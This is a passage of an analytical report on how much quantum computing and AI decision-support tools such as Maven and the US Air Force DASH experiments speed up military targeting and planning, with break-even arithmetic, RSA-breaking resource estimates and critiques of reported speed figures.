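Each quantum step is slow, so a thousandfold saving would be less useful than it sounds to a headquarters comparing courses of action. Physical qubits make errors so often that a long computation needs logical qubits, which are error-corrected units built from many physical ones. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* that a Toffoli gate, a basic logic operation, would take about 170 microseconds on an error-corrected machine. An ordinary processor performs a comparable operation in less than a billionth of a second.

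The break-even point is where the smaller number of steps makes up for their slowness. If s is the time per quantum step and R is the number of options that the classical machine checks per second, then

quantum time = (π/4) × √N × s

classical time = N ÷ R

The two are equal when √N = (π/4) × s × R. Putting that back into either line gives

break-even time = (π/4)² × s² × R

If an error-corrected quantum search step takes 10 milliseconds and the classical machine checks 10 billion options a second, both machines take about seven days to search about 6 × 10¹⁵ options. The quantum computer is faster only for larger searches, which take it more than a week.

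| Time per quantum step | Classical checks per second | Options at break-even | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 7 days |
| 10 milliseconds | 1 trillion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 2 years |
| 1 millisecond | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹³ | 1.7 hours |
| 0.3 milliseconds | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹² | 9 minutes |

If a president had ten minutes to decide, the quantum computer that takes 10 milliseconds per step could run 60,000 steps, enough to search about 5.8 billion options. The classical machine would check the same options in 0.6 seconds.

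The last row of the table fits into ten minutes, but its 0.3-millisecond step is too short for two Toffoli gates at the speed that Babbush and colleagues assumed, and even two gates would be far too few to evaluate a military plan. The 10-millisecond step leaves room for only 59 gates.

The classical machine in the example is modest by comparison. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) uses a single graphics chip that performs about 5,000 trillion simple logical operations a second. At 10 billion options a second, the chip could spend half a million operations on each. In the formula, the classical machine also checks every option, although on average it would find the right one halfway through. Allowing for that doubles the break-even time to two weeks.

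Hoefler and colleagues imagined a future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits and gates that take 10 microseconds, far better than any that exists, and allowed it a million seconds (11.6 days) to beat the chip. With a quadratic speed-up, it could do so only if evaluating an option took at most 68 simple logical operations, fewer than it takes to multiply two 32-bit numbers. They concluded that a practical advantage needs at least a cubic or quartic speed-up, where the number of classical steps is the third or fourth power of the number of quantum steps.

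Babbush and colleagues used nearly the same formula as above but without the factor (π/4)². Leaving it out turns seven days into 11.6. In their most favourable case, the quantum computer overtakes a single processor core after 2.4 hours. Overtaking 3,000 cores takes about a year. They also studied a quantum version of simulated annealing, a standard way of finding good solutions by making random changes and keeping mostly the improvements. For a problem with 512 variables, the break-even time was 320 days against one core and 880 years against a thousandfold parallel machine.

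All these researchers worked at organisations developing quantum computers, so they had no obvious reason to play down the technology. However, their result depends on slow error correction, which engineers may improve. The wait is proportional to the square of the step time, so a gate ten times faster shortens it a hundredfold. Babbush and colleagues calculated that gates a thousand times faster would cut the 880 years to 7.7 hours, but thought this would probably take a significant breakthrough. A design published in 2025 by Craig Gidney, one of those colleagues, runs six production units side by side to prepare the ingredient for a Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds. That is about seven times faster than in their paper and would shorten the wait nearly fiftyfold.

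Adding machines speeds up a classical search more than a quantum one. Dividing a search among a hundred classical computers makes it a hundred times faster, but dividing it among a hundred quantum computers makes it only ten times faster, because the time each quantum computer needs grows with the square root of the number of items it has to search.

### Planning and logistics

Military planners narrow the search by ruling out bridges that are too weak and roads that are already full, and good classical software does the same. A quantum method that used the structure of such problems might do much better than Grover's search, and this is the hope behind quantum annealing and approximate optimisation.

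In *Optimisation, Simulation, and Decision Making with Quantum Computing*, a paper for the European land force commanders' organisation Finabel, Jayaraman (2025) likens the possible plans to a landscape of hills and valleys, with the best plan at the bottom of the deepest valley. A classical search may get stuck in a shallower valley, but a quantum annealer can tunnel through the hill to a deeper one. Engineers set up the qubits so that worse plans correspond to higher energies of the system. They start the system in a state that is easy to prepare, then slowly change the conditions until the lowest energy corresponds to the best plan.

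Jayaraman overstates what annealing can do in writing that it lets quantum computers find the optimal solution. If the system is changed too quickly, it ends in a state that is not optimal, and on hard problems the time needed can grow enormously. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) describes finding a system's lowest-energy state as a task believed to be hard even for quantum computers. The paper describes a quantum advantage in cooling a quantum system to a local minimum, which need not be its lowest-energy state.

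Approximate optimisation uses a quantum computer with logic gates. The machine alternates between marking good plans and mixing the amplitudes of all the plans, and a classical computer adjusts both operations after each measurement. This may produce good plans without finding the best one, but a good plan is often enough for a commander. Nobody has proved that the method beats the best classical software on a military planning problem.

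The most concrete military example is a convoy exercise in which the Australian company Q-CTRL planned the movement of 60 convoys, about 5,000 vehicles, to a training area in Queensland. According to company figures reported by Jayaraman, a benchmark program planned a move lasting 21 hours and 19 minutes, and Q-CTRL's mixture of quantum and classical computing cut this to 19 hours and 17 minutes. The company also reported that it ran a larger problem of 120 convoys, which had taken a month to route, six times faster than the usual classical algorithm.

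A plan that is almost 10% shorter is useful because it means less night driving for tired drivers. But the figures come from the firm selling the method and compare it with only one benchmark. It is unclear from them how much of the gain came from the quantum processor, or whether the best classical software could match it. Even if the figures are accurate, a sixfold speedup cuts a month of computing to five days. That would help staff preparing an exercise or a deployment, but not a leader waiting for a radar report.

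Physicists have learned to be careful about such comparisons. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), from an American research workshop, describes a simulation of a magnetic material on an early quantum processor that beat brute-force classical methods. Other researchers then reproduced the results on classical computers by making better use of the problem's structure.

### Machine learning and the loading of data

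Several of the uses on the Czech list, including target detection and text analysis, would combine quantum computing with machine learning, the type of AI that learns patterns from examples. Much of machine learning is arithmetic on large tables of numbers, and certain quantum algorithms can in principle do some of it exponentially faster. But loading the data into the quantum computer also takes time.

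Hoefler and colleagues assumed that a hypothetical future quantum computer could take in one gigabit of data a second, compared with 10,000 for a classical chip. At those rates, the chip would read a terabyte of drone images in 0.8 seconds. The quantum computer would need more than two hours before it could start calculating, which would cancel out its exponential speedup. They therefore expect quantum computers to be useful for large calculations on small amounts of data. Reading out a long answer would also be slow, because each measurement reveals little information.

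Military intelligence usually involves large amounts of data, which is where loading a quantum computer is hardest. Jayaraman ends his series of papers by describing a distant future that includes computers able to "generate kill lists faster than any other", but a program that ranks targets has to go through intelligence in bulk. The Czech researchers also accept that preparing the data can erase the theoretical speedup.

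Other gains disappeared because researchers found faster classical algorithms. In 2016 two computer scientists published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. In 2018 Ewin Tang, then a student at the University of Texas, found a classical algorithm that was fast enough to remove the exponential advantage, assuming similarly convenient access to the data. Researchers have since done the same for several other quantum machine-learning algorithms. Useful quantum machine-learning algorithms remain possible, but a comparison with today's best classical method can quickly go out of date.

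The Czech researchers suggest that quantum computers may first help to train AI systems that then run on ordinary hardware. That might make a target-recognition program more accurate but no faster in a crisis. They also argue that some quantum models could be easier to audit than large neural networks. An officer could then more easily check a recommendation before approving it, which could matter more than speed. The Quantum Insider treats the claim about auditing as unproven.

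### Shor's algorithm and the reading of secrets

Code-breaking is a much stronger case for quantum computing. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that splits a large number into its prime factors exponentially faster than any known classical method. The only input is the number itself, so loading data into the quantum computer is not a problem.

RSA, one of the most widely used systems for protecting messages, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. MIT Technology Review's *How a quantum computer could break 2048-bit RSA encryption in 8 hours* illustrates this with the primes 593 and 829. Multiplying them to get 491,597 is easy, but recovering the two primes from 491,597 is much harder. RSA-2048 uses a 617-digit number, which no known classical method can factor in a reasonable time.

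Shor's method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the powers of 7. Their remainders when divided by 15 are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has a length of four. Half of that length gives the exponent in 7², which is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

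For a 617-digit number, the repeating pattern of remainders is far too long to write out. A quantum computer assigns amplitudes to a huge range of powers at once and computes their remainders. Interference then cancels the measurement results that do not fit the repetition, so the measurement reveals the pattern's length. The wrong answers cancel almost completely because factoring has this regularity, which is missing from a list of unrelated battle plans.

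An intelligence service with a code-breaking quantum computer could read messages it had recorded years earlier. It might also be able to forge digital signatures and so impersonate a trusted sender. During a crisis, a decrypted order could be better evidence of an enemy's intentions than another radar track. A government could learn from it that no attack was coming, or learn of a real one in time.

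Quantum computers threaten some kinds of encryption more than others. In many systems the two sides already share a secret key, and the main quantum attack on a good cipher of this type is Grover's search. At 10 milliseconds per step, this search would take about 4.6 billion years to find a 128-bit key. If each step were a thousand times faster, it would still take about 4.6 million years. New public-key systems also rely on mathematical problems that no known quantum algorithm can solve efficiently.

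### How large a code-breaking machine would have to be

The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026).

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) describes a design that would factor such a number with fewer than a million qubits in less than a week. In 2019, he and a colleague estimated that this would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. Both estimates are based on the same assumptions about hardware, including one error per thousand gates.

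In Gidney's calculation, the algorithm uses about 1,400 logical qubits. Most are idle at any given moment, and he packs these into dense storage at 430 physical qubits each. The 131 in active use take 1,352 each. With the area that produces and carries out Toffoli gates, the total is 897,864 physical qubits, which he rounds up to a million. One run takes about 12 hours and the method needs about nine successful runs, so he estimates five days in total, allowing for failed runs.

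Several designs from 2026 need far fewer qubits. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) would use a denser error-correcting code to break a key in a month with fewer than 100,000 qubits. A design that uses atoms held by lasers, reported in Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits*, would take seven months with 26,000.

Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, most of whom work for the French company Alice & Bob, give the lowest number in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that strongly suppresses bit flips (a 0 turning into a 1 or the reverse), one of the two main kinds of error. That leaves mostly the other kind to correct, so a logical qubit needs fewer physical qubits.

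| Estimate for one RSA-2048 key | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and a colleague, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, smallest version | under 100,000 | 1 month |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, faster version | 1 million | 8 hours |
| Laser-held atoms, as reported by Live Science | 26,000 | 7 months |
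| Pappalardo and colleagues, main version | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, fastest version | 610,530 | 1.25 hours |

The smaller machines depend on hardware assumptions that are harder to meet, so the rows do not form a single progression. The estimate of 22,593 assumes qubits that go about 100 years without a bit flip. Alice & Bob has reported an average of 44 minutes for a single qubit, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is far beyond anything measured. They estimate that if a qubit went only about an hour without a bit flip, extra error correction would raise the total to about 45,000, which is still very low compared with earlier estimates.

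*The Pinnacle Architecture* requires each qubit to connect to ten others, some far away on the chip. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers at Google point out that such a device might be harder to build well than a larger one with simpler wiring. They consider a machine with half a million conventionally connected qubits the better understood way to break elliptic-curve encryption, another common system. The falling estimates of how many qubits are needed reflect real progress in algorithms and error correction, but the design with the fewest qubits is not necessarily the one engineers could build first.

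### The hardware in late 2026

Current machines are much smaller than any of these designs. In July 2026, IBM (2026) announced that it and the University of Chicago had run a computation on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes, with 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 of the harder operations called T gates. IBM says that leading classical methods could not do this in a feasible time. The task, producing random samples that are hard to imitate, tests quantum computers and has no direct military use. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that cryptography and optimisation problems need between a billion and a trillion operations. Even the lower figure is more than 300,000 times the number in IBM's run.

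In October the American company Quantinuum reported that a logical qubit on its 98-qubit Helios machine had stored information with about five errors per million rounds of checking. The comparable figure for Google's Willow chip was 772, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. But the record is for memory, and errors were more than ten times as common, at about seven in 100,000, in a simple operation between two logical qubits, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). At that rate, the 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in Gidney's estimate would produce about 450,000 errors. Each logical qubit in the best version of the test also needed as many as 37 physical qubits, so Helios has room for only two of the roughly 1,400 logical qubits that Gidney's algorithm needs.

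The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is trying to find out how soon this gap might close. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, launched in 2024, is testing whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" quantum computer, one whose computational value exceeds its cost, by 2033. R&D World's *DARPA's quantum benchmarking push* (2026) describes the three stages. In Stage A, a company describes a plausible machine. In Stage B, it presents a research plan, with the risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them. In Stage C, government evaluators work with the company to verify that the machine can be built and will work.

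On 7 October 2026, DARPA moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ into Stage C, the final stage of its quantum benchmarking programme, joining Microsoft and PsiQuantum, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. In March, the head of the programme, Micah Stoutimore, had already said success by 2033 was likely, according to an announcement reported in Collins (2026), *DARPA Launches New QBI Solicitation to Evaluate Utility-Scale Quantum Computing Concepts*. IBM expects to deliver its first fault-tolerant system, one that keeps working correctly despite errors, in 2029, and Quantinuum has given the same year for its own.

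Stoutimore's forecast deserves more weight than a company's sales target because his evaluators have examined more than 20 companies. But it is still a forecast, and "utility-scale" is not a military standard. A machine could pass DARPA's test by designing new materials valuable enough to justify its cost, without giving a commander anything useful during a battle.

### Which kind of speed, and when

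Breaking encryption would speed up intelligence gathering, and it is the military use of quantum computing with the best theoretical support. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 that most industry experts expect a code-breaking machine to be built, possibly as early as the 2030s. Most of the designs above would take days or months to break each key, so such a machine would be more useful for reading stored messages than in a half-hour emergency, unless its operators had already broken the right key.

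The gain also depends on how soon defenders change their encryption. According to The Vanguard USA, the Pentagon plans to have quantum-resistant encryption on its most important systems by 2030 and across the wider force by 2031. The auditors found that none of the 24 civilian and military agencies they reviewed had fully prepared for the change. New encryption cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied.

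Quantum computing has much weaker prospects for generating options. Companies can already test quantum methods on logistics, and these might one day improve plans that staffs prepare over days or weeks. Grover's search would need far faster error correction to help on the timescale of a missile warning, and no published roadmap gives a credible date for that. If a headquarters produces courses of action in seconds during the next decade, it will almost certainly be using classical computers and AI.

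None of these algorithms would noticeably speed up carrying out a decision. Quantum computers would not transmit orders faster, and launching a missile does not require solving a large mathematical problem. Quantum code-breaking might even slow this phase if officers could no longer trust digital signatures and had to confirm orders by other means.

Hoefler and colleagues consider simulating molecules and materials the most promising use of quantum computing. Such simulation could help to develop explosives or armour over years, but it is not part of any phase of a commander's decision. Claims that quantum technology will make the oceans transparent are about quantum sensing, a different technology that measures the physical world and does not need a quantum computer.

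The belief that quantum computers speed up decisions could affect a crisis before they can do so. In NATO's scenario, the alliance reacts to intelligence that China is close to having quantum-enhanced AI, though no one has shown that it would work. A rival would probably keep a real code-breaking machine secret, so a government could not easily tell a breakthrough from a rumour. Suspicion alone could make waiting look more dangerous, as it could when a government is unsure whether submarines can be detected.

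## Tests and exercises: how much faster machines produce information and options

AI planning tools already exist, unlike quantum ones, and US forces have been testing them in exercises since 2020. Some of the reported speed figures are very large, but most come from the services that want the tools or from researchers who worked with those services. The figures usually measure how quickly a machine produced something, not whether anyone made a better decision.

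### From sensor data to ranked options

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the six functions of a decision-support system as ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. In an invented example of how these fit together, rocket launchers are shelling an army corps, and its staff must find the launchers and decide which artillery battery should fire at each.

The system first takes in data: satellite and drone images, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, weather and ammunition stocks. Computer vision software, trained on example pictures to recognise objects, marks the images that may show a launcher, so analysts need not search all of them. Data fusion software then matches reports of the same object. If a satellite photographs a launcher at 10.00 and a drone films one a kilometre away at 10.05, the images may show one launcher that moved or two different launchers.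 The program compares type, distance and likely speed, and records one target or two. If it gets this wrong, a battery may fire at an empty field, or nobody may look for the second launcher.

Next the system *generates* findings for each user. The officer in charge of the corps's artillery sees the likely threats in order of priority, with the units best able to engage them. A program can rule out pairings where the battery is out of range or has no suitable ammunition, then search for the best combination of the rest, which is called optimisation. Suppose battery A can hit launcher 1 in 4 minutes and launcher 2 in 5, while battery B needs 6 and 12. If A takes launcher 1, its quickest target, B needs 12 minutes to hit launcher 2, but swapping targets destroys both launchers within 6 minutes. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair twenty batteries with twenty launchers, but standard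 algorithms can find the best one on an ordinary computer without trying them all.

The ranking depends on the aim someone gave the program. Swapping is best if the aim is to destroy both launchers as soon as possible. If launcher 1 is about to fire on a crowded camp, the commander would rather destroy it in 4 minutes and wait 12 minutes for the other. An officer who sees only the final list cannot tell which aim produced it.

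The *enable* function also lets users rearrange the work so that, for example, a lawyer and an intelligence analyst review a target at the same time. Once a person approves a pairing, the system *automates* writing and sending the order. It *shares* the picture with other headquarters, leaving out anything an ally is not allowed to see. It also *interfaces* with older equipment, such as the computers the US Army and Marine Corps use to control artillery, so that nobody has to retype coordinates.

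Language models are useful where the material is text. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) tested Microsoft Copilot running on GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old. Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well, and could change the length and format without losing the main points. But when they repeated a conversation on another day, it gave different suggestions for no apparent reason. They also concluded that such models suit long-term analysis better than immediate judgement, partly because of delays. That conclusion is weaker because it relies largely on Copilot's answers to questions about its own limits. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would give language models narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of a document for allies, and leave scheduling to conventional algorithms.

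### Maven and the 20 people

The Maven Smart System grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed it for artillery through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers and software engineers practised the whole sequence together: finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out those they could not lawfully attack, ranking the rest, assigning them to firing units and firing. Each exercise started with simple simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. Engineers revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises.

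The first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting, and by 2025 it had 20,000 active users across the US forces. By early 2026 every combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations around the world) had licences for Maven, and news reports linked it to the fast pace of US strikes on Iran.

The best-known result is a comparison of staff numbers. According to Probasco, the corps used roughly 20 people in its targeting cell to match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

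The comparison holds the cell's performance constant, but Probasco gives no target counts, times or error rates, because Maven is an operational system and her subject was how the Army built it. Her evidence comes from interviews and from watching one development exercise in June 2023. Several other things differed between the two cases:

- The 2003 cell worked in a war against an enemy who was trying to survive. The corps was in an exercise.
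- Satellites, networks and commercial imagery improved greatly in the two decades between them. Maven gave artillery staff easy access to satellite data that they had previously lacked, so part of the gain may come from better access and not from AI.
- The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs. Maven depends on engineers from at least 21 companies, and most of them would not appear in a count of soldiers in the cell.

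Above all, the comparison measures labour, so a hundredfold cut in staff does not show that the work became a hundred times faster. If 20 people do in an hour what 2,000 did in an hour, the Army has freed 1,980 people, but the commander gets the result no sooner. Fewer handovers between people probably save time, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the corps's targeting became significantly faster, but they give no figure.

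Army leaders want faster decisions. Their goal is for a firing unit to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting decisions to reject a target as well as to attack one. If all 20 people in the cell worked separately and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per target. This could be enough time to reject an obvious mistake, but not to open the sources behind a doubtful case or phone someone who knows the area.

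Soldiers in the corps questioned the software's output. They noticed that an algorithm became less accurate when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. A unit in a sudden crisis might lack the advantages these soldiers had, including engineers working beside them and regular exercises that showed them the software's weaknesses.

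Firing faster also shifts the delay to resupply. A corps that finds and hits targets more quickly runs out of ammunition sooner, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that staff still arrange resupply by voice, email and chat, using stock reports that have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The two researchers propose adding stock information to Maven, which could then continuously update a draft ammunition order.

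### Where 72 hours go

Planning a day of air strikes shows more clearly where software could save time, because US doctrine sets a fixed schedule for each stage. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and the military reaffirmed it in 2018 and 2024.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day | Work | What software could do, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | Commanders set priorities | Not examined |
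| Target development | 60 to 36 | Staff nominate and rank targets | Keep one current list for every headquarters |
| Choice of weapons | 48 to 18, shared with allocation | Planners match targets to weapons and units | Gather the information, but leave the planning to people |
| Allocation | 48 to 18, shared with choice of weapons | Planners schedule aircraft, crews and tankers | Draft the whole schedule in minutes |
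| Writing of orders | 18 to 12 | Staff fill in call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling points | Write the documents almost automatically |

The finished order goes out 12 hours before the flying day begins.

The largest saving the study quantifies is in allocation, which now takes perhaps 12 to 18 hours. With software it might take a few hours, nearly all of them for human review. If allocation fell from 15 hours to 3, and writing the orders fell from 6 hours to 1, the cycle would shrink from 72 hours to 55. Even if both steps took no time, 51 hours would remain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also expect target development to become faster, judging by what Maven did for artillery, but they do not estimate by how much. These are all forecasts, since nobody has yet built a system that manages the whole cycle.

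Flexibility may matter more than the total. The target list closes 36 hours before flying. Adding a target after that means taking an aircraft from another mission, which disrupts the plans for its tanker, its escorts and the other missions that shared them. Planners rarely have time to work through all the consequences. A few aircraft stand by for urgent targets, but they cannot take on dozens. Software could recalculate the schedule and show planners what each change would disrupt.

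It could also prevent mistaken attacks caused by outdated target lists. Separate headquarters often edit their own copies of the target list, partly because secrecy rules and poor connections prevent them from sharing one. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a headquarters with an old copy may still attack it.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco base much of their optimism on companies such as FedEx, UPS and Amazon, which constantly solve a similar scheduling problem. The comparison is mathematically sound, but these companies do not have to plan for enemy attacks on their vehicles or destinations that move, and a late parcel is far less serious than a civilian death. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge the problem of delivering under attack and note that the Army is already funding research on it.

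The study finds that limited access to information is a bigger obstacle than software. The parcel companies know where every vehicle and driver is, but individual US military units keep much of the equivalent information to themselves. In one example, a target requires four long-range missiles, and a squadron has two free pilots and two aircraft that can carry two missiles each. The program still cannot determine whether the mission is possible, because only the squadron knows whether those pilots are qualified to use that missile, so someone has to call and ask.

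Data owners are reluctant to share because they fear that outsiders will misread their figures or find mistakes in them. A Pentagon review called for better data sharing twenty years ago, and in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered all parts of the department to open up their data. Information on enemy forces and friendly positions now moves almost instantly, but the sharing of data on trucks, spare parts and pilots' qualifications has improved much less.

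### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested the generation of options more directly. In its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams get two weeks to write tools for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In the first experiment, according to ExecutiveGov, battle managers played a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. The Air Force claimed that planning became seven times faster with no more mistakes than before. The design is reasonable, but some of the improvement could come from practice.

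| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 | MASH, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose weapons for a target | Plan a sequence of actions | Identify, match and plan in one chain |
| People alone | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes | 50 to 60 minutes for one task |
| With AI tools | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under 1 minute | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time, by one officer's account |
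| Valid options | About 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people | No figures published |

The 16-minute and 8-second figures come from Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By those figures, the machine was 120 times faster at delivering its set of options and 400 times faster per option. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. The published accounts do not reconcile these numbers. All of them indicate a large gain, but anyone quoting one should state what it measures.

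The officers also differed in emphasis when they described the quality of the software's output. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one correction to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Claude said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager who took part, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

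These statements are compatible because a tool can match the human error rate and still produce many more wrong plans if it produces more plans overall. Two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of those 300 would be wrong. The tools ranked their suggestions, so nobody had to read all 300, but a subtle error can affect the top-ranked suggestion as easily as the lowest.

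Checking the options reduces the time saved. If an officer needs a minute to check each of Claude's ten options, the process takes just over 10 minutes instead of 16 and gives the officer ten options instead of three. But to get close to the hundredfold gain, the officer would have to approve a plan almost without reading it.

In DASH 3, teams from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and evaluators judged 48% of those plans "viable and tactically valid". The best tool scored 97% on the same measure, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account. DASH 3's organisers saw no hallucinations (false statements that a language model makes up).

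Ohlund himself listed the reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant, an airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Because real performance data is secret, everyone worked with unclassified approximations, which people used to the real figures found unfamiliar. Both sides received about 20 pages of background, and the human participants forgot or misremembered parts of it, whereas Ohlund said the computer does not forget.

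The software seems to have done much better than stressed people on unfamiliar problems with a lot of new data, conditions that a real crisis might share. This does not show that it would beat an experienced crew doing its usual job. The comparison also uses the best of several tools but the typical human result, and the Air Force has not published the scores of the other tools or of the best human team.

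The winning company had also standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use the briefing. A two-week experiment leaves time for this, but in a war the data changes hourly. An industry team in DASH 2 also reported trouble combining different sources. Both experiences support Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's view that data is the main obstacle.

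Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that units can carry out. Ohlund said that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use. The MASH experiment of May 2026 linked three functions, and tools from different companies passed data to one another. Captain Adam Sochia, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could do five or six such tasks in the same time.

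One officer's impression is not a measurement, but a smaller gain for the whole chain is what arithmetic would predict. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and software makes that step *s* times faster, then

speed-up of the whole task = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes, 16 of which go to generating options. Making that step 120 times faster cuts it to 8 seconds, but the other steps still take 44 minutes, so the whole task becomes only 1.36 times faster. To gain more, the force has to speed up the other steps too. One risk of these systems that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list is pressure to cut the time for human judgement.

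### Deception and the final choice

In DASH 3 the machines worked from a briefing that people had checked, including figures for how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Neither the Air Force nor the reporters who covered the experiments describe an opponent who planted false data. A real enemy would use decoys, imitate radio signals and try to corrupt the sensors. If false figures got into the briefing, the tool would retain them along with the rest.

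Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain why this is hard to guard against. An image program trained on European winter scenes may fail in a desert, and one trained on sharp pictures may fail on blurred ones. Many programs report a confidence level, but it can be high even when the output is wrong. Nobody yet has tools that reliably warn an operator when an output is likely to be false. The simulation used in the 2025 DASH series could not fully represent even ordinary weather, so organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed.

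The published scores also cover only the list of options. They do not show which option the officers picked, whether it was better than the one they would have chosen unaided, or how often they caught a bad recommendation. Air Force researchers collected data on performance, workload and teamwork that could show some of this, but the accounts of the experiments do not include the results.

They do report that operators came to trust the tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began DASH 3 as a sceptic. She said some of the machine's suggestions were "about 80% solutions", which gave her a good foundation to build on and increased her trust. Treating the output as a first draft is sensible, provided operators have time to supply the missing 20%. But growing trust is a good sign only if the tools are reliable, and two weeks with prepared data is a short time to find that out. With less time or more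 trust, operators could slip into automation bias and accept the output without properly checking it.

The Air Force is now moving to harder problems. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the rules of engagement changed during a later experiment, but she gives no figures for speed or validity. Ohlund said that the work had focused on game theory, the study of how opponents respond to each other's choices, and that participants would face ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such tests would be closer to a real crisis but harder to score. Evaluators can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach a target, but they will often disagree about whether attacking it was wise.

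## Records of war: how far commanders rely on machine recommendations

Wartime decisions, unlike those in the Air Force's experiments, have real consequences, but armed forces keep most of the details secret. The best-documented cases are the American campaign against Iran in 2026 and Israel's war in Gaza. In both, officials insist that people approved the strikes, so the argument is about how much those people checked the machines' recommendations.

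### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Staff had prepared target lists in advance and many units could fire at once, so nobody had to make decisions at the average rate of one target every 86 seconds. The speed at which staff prepared the lists matters more than the rate of strikes.

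The accounts agree that AI made this work much faster, but differ on how much. Admiral Cooper, whose Central Command ran the campaign, wrote that AI tools could cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Kahn and colleagues, relying on press reports, write that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that staff once needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

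All three statements could be true, because a program might find a file in seconds while a staff takes minutes to assemble a list. None of them gives the time a person spent on a single target, and the Pentagon has published no timings.

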